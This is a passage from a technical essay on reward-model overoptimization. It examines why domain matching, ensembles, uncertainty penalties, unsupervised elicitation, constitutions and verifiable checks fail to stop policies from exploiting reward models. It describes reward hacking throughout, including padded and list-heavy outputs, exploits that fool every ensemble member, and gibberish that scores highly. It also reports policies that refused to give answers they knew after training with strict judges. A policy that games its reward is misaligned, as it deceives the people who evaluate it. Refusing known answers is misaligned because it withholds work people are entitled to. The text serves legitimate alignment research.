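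Now suppose the representation adds 1 to every old input and subtracts 1 from every new one. Both sets are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, so no critic can tell them apart. But the old inputs have label 1 above 0.5 and the new ones have label 1 below it, so any classifier that gets every old input right gets every new one wrong. Matching has reduced the divergence in the domain-adaptation bound described earlier to zero, but it has raised the joint error λ from 0 to 1. Developers can't detect that increase without labels for the new inputs.

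*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* explains why the usual theory does not account for this. The standard bounds hold for a fixed representation, but these methods change the representation. If the new one gives two different inputs the same features, no scoring head can give them different scores.

The same thing can happen to exploits. Suppose a reward model computes a single feature and uses it as the score. In the old comparisons, half of the responses are winners with a feature of 1 and half are losers with a feature of 0. The policy now writes three kinds of response:

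| Kind of response | Share of outputs | Feature before matching | Feature after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly good, like the old winners | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Clearly poor, like the old losers | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit, unlike anything labeled | 20% | 0.4 | 1 |

Before matching, the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 × (1 − 0.4), or 0.12. The old comparisons fix the features of the good and poor responses, so training can reduce the distance only by changing the exploit's feature. When that feature reaches 1, the distance is zero, and the reward model scores exploits as highly as responses people preferred. Its fit to the old labels hasn't changed, and the critic measures no remaining difference, so both parts of DIAL's training loss look ideal.

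If the policy had written 50% good responses and 30% poor ones, matching would have moved the exploits' feature to 0, which is correct. The exploits are the same in both cases, but matching groups them with the winners or the losers, depending on which group is too small to match the old half-and-half split. It would treat a new kind of excellent response the same way. If exploits later replaced most of the good responses, leaving 20% good and 30% poor, matching would push the exploits' feature back up to 1.

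Matching also conflicts with the aim of policy training, which is to make good responses more common. If the features of old and new responses have exactly the same distribution, so do the scores computed from them, so the policy's average score equals that of the old responses however much the policy has improved. The reward model may still rank responses to the same prompt correctly. Matching is also only partial in practice, because DIAL gives the critic's loss a small weight.

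Zhao and colleagues prove a related result for classifiers. When the share of each label differs between the old and new data, a classifier whose features match exactly across the two must make some errors. For example, if 50% of old responses and 90% of new ones are good, the classifier must still call the same share of each set good, so its error rates on the two sets add up to at least 40 percentage points.

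### When matching does help

Matching works well when the new responses differ from the old ones only in ways that don't affect preference, the old labels are enough to learn what does affect it, and the mix of good and bad responses stays about the same. Translation comes close to meeting these conditions. For one test, Wu and Choudhury machine-translated English Reddit questions and answers into Korean, Thai and Chinese, which changed the language but largely kept the content and its quality.

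| Change from labeled to new data | Old labels only | DIAL | Trained on labels for the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to three other languages | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal rewrites to original Reddit posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labeled examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Essay fragments to whole essays (correlation with human scores) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

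On translated text, DIAL did as well as a reward model trained on labels in the new language. On whole essays, it closed less than a fifth of the gap. Fragments don't show how well an essay develops its argument, so the old labels probably determine less about how to score whole essays. A simpler method that used no unlabeled essays did about as well as DIAL, with a correlation of 0.57.

Wu and Choudhury also tested whether DIAL could avoid a misleading feature. The task was to pick the odd one out from five foods. If the labeled lists each contain four desserts and one other food, "choose whatever isn't a dessert" fits every label as well as the correct rule does. On lists of other foods, a reward model trained only on the old labels averaged 32% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. DIAL averaged 56% and beat that model on all 20 combinations of old and new categories.

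The unlabeled data seems to break a tie here, probably because of how often each feature occurs. On the dessert lists, 20% of the items are not desserts, compared with about 95% on the lists of four fruits and one other food, so a critic can easily use this feature to distinguish the two kinds of list. The odd item, which is the right answer, makes up 20% of every list, so a feature that marks it does not help the critic distinguish them. Matching therefore favours the correct rule.

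The method can fail even in this task. Wu and Choudhury describe a case where each labeled list has fruits and one vegetable, while each new list has vegetables and one fruit. The network could give fruits and vegetables matching features and still learn to reward "not fruit", which is wrong on every new list. They suggest using more varied unlabeled data to make this less likely.

Matching works well for some of the changes that policy training can produce. Suppose a reward model has wrongly learned to reward friendly greetings, and the policy now opens every answer with one. If the quality of the answers is otherwise unchanged, matching pushes the network to drop the greeting from its features, and the policy no longer gains by adding it. But if the policy has instead started to check its calculations, which people do value, the critic can use that feature to identify new outputs just as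 easily. Matching then pushes the network to drop that feature too.

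## Can unlabeled outputs at least show where the reward model is wrong?

Even if unlabeled outputs can't correct a reward model, they might help developers locate its doubtful judgements by finding responses whose scores are more likely than average to be wrong. This would be useful, but it is only part of a repair. Abstaining means preventing the policy from benefiting from those scores, and correcting means ranking the responses as people would.

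If we remove the long pairs from the length example, a method could detect that the labels include no 900-word answers and stop rewarding the policy for writing them, without knowing whether people like long answers. Only correcting the reward model requires that knowledge, so the two-world proof doesn't rule out locating possible errors or abstaining.

### Turning doubt into a penalty

One way to locate doubtful scores is to train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and see where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests two cautious ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of such an ensemble:

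$$R_{\text{low}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = \bar{R} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (R_i - \bar{R})^2$$

$R_{\text{low}}$ is the lowest score in the ensemble. $R_{\text{pen}}$ is the average score $\bar R$ minus a multiple of the variance. If one model overrates a response and the others don't, both formulas remove most of the policy's incentive to write it.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a single reward model and measure how far a response lies from the labeled data. Let *e* be the response's features in the reward model's last layer. The penalty is

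$$U = b\,\sqrt{e^{\top} M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{i} e_i e_i^{\top}$$

where the sum runs over all labeled responses, λ is now a small constant that makes *M* invertible, and *b* sets the size of the penalty. *U* is small when the labeled responses contain many examples of the same combination of features.

In the example with four types of answer, people compared 10,000 good formatted answers with 10,000 bad plain ones. Suppose the last layer has one feature for quality and one for formatting, each 0 or 1, and the reward model has wrongly learned to reward formatting. With λ and *b* both at 1, the penalty works out as follows:

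| Answer | Score | Penalty | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, formatted | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Good, plain | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Bad, formatted | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Bad, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty applies to exactly the two types that the labels don't settle. It also limits the damage, because the policy now gets a higher reward for good formatted answers than for bad ones. But the penalty is the same for both types, so it doesn't show which one people prefer, and good plain answers rank last.

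The calculation also assumes that the last layer still represents quality. If training had left only the formatting feature, a bad formatted answer would have the same features as a good one and would receive almost no penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that *U* plus a constant bounds the reward model's error with high probability, but the proof assumes an infinitely wide network.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a gold reward model, the distance penalty rose as the proxy's scores diverged from the gold scores. Disagreement among three smaller reward models, together about the size of the proxy, tracked the divergence less closely, and on summaries the correlation was negative. They then trained policies with reward models fitted to human preferences, and GPT-4 and human labelers judged the responses. On summaries, the policy with the distance penalty won 50% of comparisons against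 ordinary PPO and lost 30%. On dialogue, it won 33.5% and lost 27%.

### How much ensembles help

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports larger gains. Its main experiments used ensembles of five 44-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In one condition, a quarter of the training labels were deliberately flipped. With best-of-12,500 sampling, both cautious formulas avoided overoptimization, but the plain average did not when labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than a single model's with noisy labels and 30% higher with clean ones.

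With PPO, the cautious formulas needed a KL penalty with a strength of only 0.01. A single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. However, these conditions favour an ensemble because the experimenters flipped labels at random. The five models therefore did not all learn the same wrong rule from the noise, as they might from tired annotators' mistakes.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained on human comparisons and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each task's preference data, changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They combined these into ensembles of five, whose members either came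 from different pretrained models or shared one and differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

On ordinary held-out comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models scored the same 64 summaries, they gave the top score to the same one 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and only 26% if they didn't. Where the labels don't determine how outputs should be ranked, the ranking therefore depends largely on pretraining, and models that differ only in fine-tuning tend to agree.

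The table gives results for summaries when the ensemble averages its members' scores. A larger reward model, trained on the same preference data, evaluated the outputs.

| Measure | Different pretraining | Different fine-tuning only | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over the starting policy, best of 64, 3B reward models | 90.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Score after reinforcement learning, 770M reward models | 2.04 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
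| Score after reinforcement learning, 220M reward models | −0.82 | −1.31 | −1.78 |

Different pretraining gave the best result in every row. The last two rows come from runs with a very weak KL penalty. With a penalty ten times as strong, the smallest models all led to scores of about −0.4, so even the more diverse ensemble had been overoptimized. The evaluator's scores may also understate the damage, since it was trained on the same labels. A separate language model that was not trained on them detected more.

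Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for exploits that survived the ensemble. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble with different pretraining, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. The ensemble didn't prevent these changes because all its members rewarded them. They point out that ensembles can capture uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

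Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one shared network with a separate linear layer for each member, and takes the lowest score. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which small trainable adapters worked better than separate linear layers. Sharing a network saves memory, but it also makes the members more likely to make the same mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a convergence rate for averages over different training runs to explain why ensembles reduce reward hacking. Averaging wouldn't remove the lists and overlong summaries, though, because all the runs shared those errors.

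### Five models and one wrong answer

Suppose five reward models score four answers to the same prompt. The fifth column shows each answer's average score minus half the variance of its scores, because a weight of one half on the variance worked best in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance | True reward |
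|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit of one model | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 | 1 |
| Exploit of all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Excellent, unusual answer | 6, 1, 3, 1, 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 4 |

Both cautious formulas rank the answer that exploits one model below the ordinary answer, but the average does not. The answer that exploits all five models ranks first under every formula. Its variance is zero, so the ensemble's scores indicate no more uncertainty about it than about the ordinary answer, even though every model is off by 5 points.

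More statistics on the scores wouldn't help. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each model's score as the true quality *q* plus an error $e_j$, and note that for any function *h* of the response,

$$q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h)$$

A score of 4 from every model could therefore mean a true reward of 4 and no error, or a true reward of −1 and an error of 5. The models disagree by the same amount in both cases because *h* cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Telling the cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble or a further assumption.

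Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding models. If the errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, then *J* models reduce the variance of the average error only as much as

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four real judges was worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error that the whole panel shares.

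They also tested panels on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. A small model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and at least one was correct on 37% of the test problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score from five judges gave a correct answer on 10%. Panels of five did about 3 points better than single judges, but using the lowest score or adding an uncertainty penalty did not clearly improve on the plain average.

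Disagreement can also guide which outputs to send to human labelers, as it does for Sun and colleagues, but its value for this is uncertain too. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random, and that estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error. One possible reason is that the ensemble members all shared a pretrained model.

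### Estimating accuracy without labels

Estimating how often the reward model is wrong on the policy's outputs is, in general, no easier than finding the individual mistakes. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even someone with complete knowledge of the old labeled distribution and the new unlabeled one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift also determine how people would label the new inputs. Anyone who knew how people would label them could build the best possible classifier directly.

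For example, suppose a model calls an answer correct if it sounds confident. In the old data, half of the answers are correct. Correct answers sound confident 90% of the time and wrong ones 40%, so the model is right 75% of the time. After training, 85% of the policy's answers sound confident. Here are two explanations:

- The policy now answers correctly 90% of the time, and correct and wrong answers sound confident as often as before. The model's accuracy is then 87%.
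- The policy just sounds confident more often, and a confident answer is as likely to be correct as before. The model's accuracy is then 72%.

The unlabeled outputs are the same in both cases. If the policy has learned to sound confident specifically when it is wrong, the accuracy could be even lower. Garg and colleagues similarly contrast covariate shift with a change in how common each label is to show that no single method can work for both.

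Covariate shift does determine the accuracy if the old data cover every new input, but a reward model's labels often lack that coverage.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless found a method that often works. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples above it equals the classifier's known accuracy on them, then uses the share of new examples above that threshold to estimate accuracy on the new ones. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But policy training searches for inputs on which the reward model is confidently wrong, and nothing in those benchmarks did this to the classifier. If a reward model scores an exploit 4 and a good response 1, its confidence in the wrong choice is σ(3), or 95%. As such pairs become more common, the estimated accuracy rises while the true accuracy falls.

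### Inconsistencies that need no labels

Developers can recognise some errors without a careful comparison. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading reward models can score meaningless text above good reference answers. Simple readability checks might catch such text, but they wouldn't catch an exploit written in fluent prose.

Other errors appear when a reward model judges the same pair of answers twice. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines cases where a model reverses its preference after changes that keep the meaning and shouldn't affect which answer people prefer. If people's preference does stay the same, exactly one of the model's two judgments is wrong. So if 10% of pairs flip this way, the average error rate over the original and changed pairs must be at least 5%. We can calculate this minimum without any labels.

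When a rewording flips the reward model's verdict, the flip doesn't show which verdict is wrong. Developers could take the majority verdict over many rewordings, but they would then be using consistency as a source of labels, and a consistent verdict can still be wrong. For example, a reward model that always scores the longer answer higher will pass any test in which the longer answer stays longer after rewording. The test also relies on people, not the policy's outputs, to judge which changes shouldn't matter.

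### The price of caution

Policy training is supposed to produce answers better than those in the labeled data, and such answers are often unusual. In the table of five models, the excellent answer has the highest true reward, but both cautious formulas rank it below the ordinary one. The models disagree about the excellent answer because the labeled data contains little like it, and they disagree about many exploits for the same reason. A stronger penalty therefore protects against more exploits but also blocks more improvements.

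Zhang and colleagues argue that penalizing every response separately is too pessimistic. Their alternative, AdvPO, takes the scoring rules compatible with the labels, finds the one least favourable to the policy's average output, and measures the policy against reference answers. On summaries, it won 67% of comparisons with the separate penalty and lost 30%. A version without the reference answers won 17% of comparisons with the full version and lost 74%. Much of the advantage seems to come from the reference answers. These can be answers that people have marked as good, so the gain doesn't come from unlabeled outputs alone.

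Caution can also spread further than developers intend. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained policies to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A language model judged the answers, and a policy earned 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for declining. With a lenient judge, the policies never learned to decline, so the researchers made the judge stricter. At the strictest setting, it accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer only 96% likely to be correct.

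The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, correctly answered twelve questions about capitals of former states among the 750 training questions, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, on questions not used in training, the policy declined to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten them. Overall accuracy and the overall rate of declining did not reveal these refusals.

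A panel of judges offered little protection. On one dataset, when one of four judges from different laboratories rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. Yue and Vance also tried a majority vote of five judges at the same strictness. The two policies they trained with it refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known.

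## Where else could information about human preference come from?

Developers can stop a policy from exploiting doubtful scores without knowing what people prefer, but they need that information to rank the doubtful outputs correctly. If the old comparisons don't settle the ranking and nobody judges the new outputs, the information must come from another source. The five main candidates are a pretrained language model, the requirement that judgements be consistent, written principles, stated invariances (such as a rule that length alone should not affect the score) and checks against the world. People supplied much of this information, though often years earlier or in a form other than comparisons.

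### What a pretrained model has already read

A pretrained language model has learned a good deal about what people value from the many reviews, arguments and corrections in its training data. That information came from people who were writing for other purposes, before the policy existed.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, extract it with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM takes unlabeled examples and searches for the set of labels that the pretrained model finds easiest to predict from one another. It gives a labeled dataset *D* the score

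$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label, *P* is the pretrained model's probability for that label after it has read all the other labeled examples, and α sets the balance between the two terms. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as labels that call response A better than B and also B better than A.

The paper illustrates the score with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the opposite of each. Suppose we label the statements that favour honesty and correct code as true and the others as false. If the model assigns each label a probability of 0.9 given the other three labelled statements, the sum of the logarithms is −0.42. Labels that favour honesty but also hacking the tests don't fit a single idea of harmlessness.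 If the model assigns each of those a probability of 0.2, the sum is −6.4.

Calling all four statements true might score well on the first term, because the next label is easy to predict when all the others are the same. The count of contradictions is meant to prevent this. Without that count, ICM almost always collapsed to a single label on preference data.

The search starts from a few examples with random labels, typically eight. At each step, ICM picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes even if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on. Keeping some of these worse changes helps it recover from early mistakes.

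Wen and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca, a dataset in which people chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on ICM's labels agreed with the majority of four annotators on 68.0% of test pairs. The same model reached 65.5% when fine-tuned on human labels and 65.2% when fine-tuned on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chat model. Each human training label came from only one annotator, which put human labels at a disadvantage. The test set had 933 pairs, so the sampling error on each figure is about 1.5 points, and the 2.5-point lead over human labels is not large relative to that error.

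Better human labels were harder for ICM to match. With 5,000 pairs and a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained on ICM's labels averaged 79% on RewardBench, less than one trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. On the two hardest parts of the benchmark, the model trained on human labels reached 66%, while most of the others scored close to chance.

The researchers also trained an assistant against each of these two reward models for 250,000 episodes, which gave the assistants a real chance to find exploits. The assistants scored about the same on average, though the one trained with the ICM reward model did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But another reward model scored them, so an exploit that also worked on that model would have counted as an improvement.

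ICM can correct a coverage error if the missing preference is common enough for the pretrained model to have learned it. It may also correct a label error if the model is more accurate than the annotators. In one test, the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Annotators were right 60% of the time, while ICM was right about 80% of the time, which matched training on the correct answers. However, that task has a factual answer, whereas a preference between two writing styles does not.

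ICM fails when a preference is unusual. Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to choose the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing. The unlabeled poems didn't help because they only give the pretrained model something to judge. The information about which poem is better has to come from the model, for the reason given in the section on tied reward functions.

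*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when such methods should work. It defines coherence as the log probability that a pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers jointly, which is closely related to ICM's first term. It proves a lower bound on accuracy that improves as the pretrained model gives the correct set of answers a higher probability. But the bound guarantees nothing without some labels, and for purely unsupervised learning the paper offers only a conjecture.

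Their sauce example also shows why the most coherent answers may not be the most popular. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% use it on neither and split evenly among four other combinations, at 17.5% each. The most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both, although most people don't use it at all. Selecting preferences for coherence can likewise favour a minority with a well-defined taste over a majority whose tastes vary.

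### Consistency on its own

Earlier work relied almost entirely on consistency. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for knowledge in a language model's internal activations. CCS completes each yes-or-no question with both answers, giving the statements $x^+$ ("yes") and $x^-$ ("no"). It then trains a probe, a small classifier on the activations, to give each statement a probability *p* of being true. The loss is the average over questions of

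$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rules out the easy solution of giving both statements 0.5. The loss uses no labels.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. CCS was also less affected by misleading prompts. With wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. These results are evidence that the models represented something close to truth.

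But the loss does not identify truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can give zero loss. Let *h* be 1 or 0 according to the feature's value for each question, and set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The first term becomes $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2$, which is zero. The second is also zero, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero.

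The same holds for preferences. A probe that always ranks the longer response higher has a loss of zero, and so does one that always ranks the shorter response higher. So consistency alone can't correct any of the four kinds of error.

Farquhar and colleagues note that their theorem shows only that such probes exist, and their experiments test whether training finds them. They ended half of a set of film review prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". The CCS probes then classified the reviews no better than chance, and many perfectly predicted which word ended the prompt. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

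Later attempts to remove distracting features face a similar problem. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the original method removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, which is the answer word. It then implicitly relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge, which it may not be. On the Alpaca preferences, CCS reached only 53.0%.

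The loss also doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", and in a reward model the wrong choice would reverse every preference. Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice was more accurate. That requires knowing the correct answers, though they describe a way to choose without them in principle.

The theorem is less of a problem for ICM because ICM's score depends on what the pretrained model can predict. Wen and colleagues present this as their answer to Farquhar's objection. It only partly works, because the model can also easily predict labels that follow a rule such as "the longer response wins" once it has seen enough examples.

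*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness across a range of methods. One test was to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem when the prompt also described a character agreeing with one of them at random. Other versions added punctuation to one solution or changed its tense. Accuracy fell most when the added feature was most prominent, and no method was reliable. Combining several methods, or mixing in labels from an easier task, helped only partly.

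They did not test ICM itself. The closest method they tested relabels each example repeatedly, using the other examples as context. Earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's.

These results matter when a policy is learning an exploit. Early on, some of its responses contain the exploit and others don't, so the exploit may be the most prominent difference in many pairs. A method that finds the most prominent difference would then label responses by whether they contain the exploit.

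### Written principles and the judge that applies them

The experimenters could have solved the poem task with a one-sentence instruction to prefer poems that mention the sun. Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, uses written instructions like this. People write a set of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges which of two responses follows them better. People provide about a page of text instead of thousands of labels, and they can write it before training and revise it when they see a problem.

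A principle can resolve a coverage error because it applies to outputs that nobody has compared. It can also correct a label error if its writers thought more carefully than hurried annotators did. But it has to be specific enough to decide the case. "Choose the more helpful response" doesn't specify how much extra detail is worth a longer read, so the judge's choice depends on whatever it has learned elsewhere.

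Even a clear instruction may not control what the judge evaluates. Canavan and colleagues used political statements with two unrelated labels, accuracy and political leaning, and wrote prompts that asked for one or the other. Most methods recovered political leaning well and accuracy poorly, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The experiment used a pretrained model with no training in following instructions, so a commercial judge would probably do better.

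Commercial judges have a different limitation, which is that they learned from human preference data and may have learned the annotators' mistakes too. Wen and colleagues suggest this as a reason why GPT-4o's labels did no better than human labels on Alpaca. If the judge's annotators and the reward model's annotators both overrate confident answers, the judge will confirm the reward model's error.

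Asking the judge more often won't remove such a bias, nor will rewriting a principle that was already clear. Wen and colleagues propose using ICM to label which response follows a constitution better, but say people would still have to check whether the model interprets the constitution as intended. People would therefore still need to judge some actual outputs, though perhaps far fewer.

### Stated invariances

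An invariance is a statement that some change to a response should not affect its score. In the example with four types of answer, one invariance resolves a coverage error that a million unlabeled outputs could not. The labels there fit any reward that gives *w* points for quality and 1 − *w* for formatting. Suppose developers add that a change in formatting alone should not affect the score. A good formatted answer scores *w* + (1 − *w*), or 1, and a good plain answer scores *w*. These scores are equal only if *w* = 1, so the reward must depend on quality alone.

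To train a reward model this way, developers can strip the headings and bullet points from existing responses with a program and treat each response and its plain version as a tie. If *d* is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-d)$$

It has its lowest value, 0.69, at *d* = 0 and rises to 0.81 at *d* = 1. Developers can create any number of these pairs, but all of them carry the same single human judgement.

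That judgement can be wrong. Someone who asks for a table wants formatting, and a reward model trained to ignore formatting would no longer distinguish a table from a paragraph. Length is harder still, because most edits that lengthen a response, such as adding an example, also add content. Repeating a sentence is an exception. The earlier results on length corrections showed that methods that suppress length can do badly on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

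Someone also has to know which feature to name. Yang and colleagues criticize methods that target length or sycophancy because developers can't easily anticipate everything a policy might exploit. Unlabeled outputs can help with this. A developer who reads a hundred of them may notice that every answer now opens with a compliment, but still has to decide whether that should count.

Developers could instead look for invariances by comparing datasets, treating a feature as incidental if it predicts preference in one dataset but not in another. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that people or models preferred the longer response in 59% of pairs in one dataset about helpfulness, but in only 34% in one about harmlessness. A method that kept only stable features would drop length. But longer answers may really be more helpful and short refusals safer, in which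 case length is informative in both datasets. Deciding whether length is incidental or informative again takes judgement from outside the data. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) similarly argues that no algorithm can generalize to every possible change of environment without structural assumptions.

A stated invariance can also correct a label error. If tired annotators rewarded padding, their comparisons will conflict with the rule against padding during training. Developers can then give the rule more weight, but they should do so only if they trust it more than the comparisons.

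### Checks against the world

For some tasks, people mostly want a correct answer, and a program can test for it by running code, verifying a formal proof or comparing a number with a known solution. The information comes from whoever wrote the tests or the answer key, and from whoever decided that passing them was what mattered. Unlike an old label, a check applies directly to the policy's latest output.

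A proof already determines a proof checker's result, so running the checker only makes existing information usable. A measurement, such as testing whether a recommended part fits a machine, adds new information.

A check can correct coverage errors and label errors about correctness, even when an output is unusual or people find it convincing. But a check can be incomplete. In the experiment on misleading programs, the reward came from the two simplest unit tests, which a wrong program could pass. Checking only the final number in a mathematics problem has the same weakness, since wrong steps can lead to the right number. Wen and colleagues used a language model to compare the intermediate steps with a reference solution when they prepared their mathematics data, so even this task needed a learned judge.

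Wen and colleagues also point out that verifiable rewards are unavailable for most tasks. Even when an answer can be checked, the check may cover only part of what people care about. Two correct answers pass even if one is clear and the other buries its conclusion in four paragraphs of padding. The reward model still has to rank them, and it is still biased toward length.

### Do borrowed labels carry over?

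When no check exists, developers may use labels from another model. In weak-to-strong training, a controlled version of this, a small teacher model learns from human or other trusted labels and then labels new pairs for a larger student model. Researchers use this setup to study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Le and colleagues tested whether a student's gains carry over to other datasets. They used three preference datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained the teacher on the original labels for half of the training pairs, and the student on the teacher's labels for the other half. They then tested the student on the other datasets in the same category, without further training.

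The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama teacher and an 8-billion-parameter Llama student. In every row but the last, the training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which, like Anthropic Helpful, is a dataset of human preferences.

| Reward model | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Student, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% |
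| Student with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% |
| Student, principle-based rationales | 58.4% | 62.9% |
| Large model, original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% |
| Large model, original Anthropic Helpful labels | 72.6%* | 67.8%* |

\* The last row lists the model's own training dataset first: it scored 72.6% on Anthropic Helpful and 67.8% on HelpSteer3.

The student beat its teacher on both datasets, but on Anthropic Helpful it was barely better than guessing. It trailed the model trained on that dataset's own labels by 18.2 points. Replacing the teacher's labels with the original HelpSteer3 labels would have closed 6.6 of those points, leaving 11.7. Across all the datasets and both model families, the average gap was 6.4 points, of which 5.2 remained with the original labels. Most of the loss therefore came from using labels for the wrong dataset rather than from the teacher's mistakes.

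The paper's own remedy is anchoring, which penalizes the student for moving its internal features away from those of the pretrained model. In the table, anchoring recovered all the accuracy on Anthropic Helpful that the student had lost by training on the teacher's labels, which suggests that ordinary training had overwritten something useful. But anchoring did not supply the information that only the new labels contained. With Qwen models, the anchored student scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its teacher's 59.4%.

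In the row with principle-based rationales, the strong pretrained model wrote the rationales and the weak model chose the final label. This method predicted the preferences of HelpSteer3's annotators much worse and those of Anthropic Helpful's better. The improvement on Anthropic Helpful did not extend to other datasets. Averaged over all the transfers to new datasets, this method was the furthest from a model trained on the right labels, by 8.1 points.

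Le and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets differ in their prompts, response styles and annotation rules. Some of the gap may come from annotators applying different standards, which would not happen if the same people judged a policy's outputs as it drifted. On the other hand, the responses in these datasets were not optimized to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The study is good evidence that borrowed labels can fail to transfer, but it doesn't measure how badly they would fail during policy training.

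### One padded, confident, wrong answer

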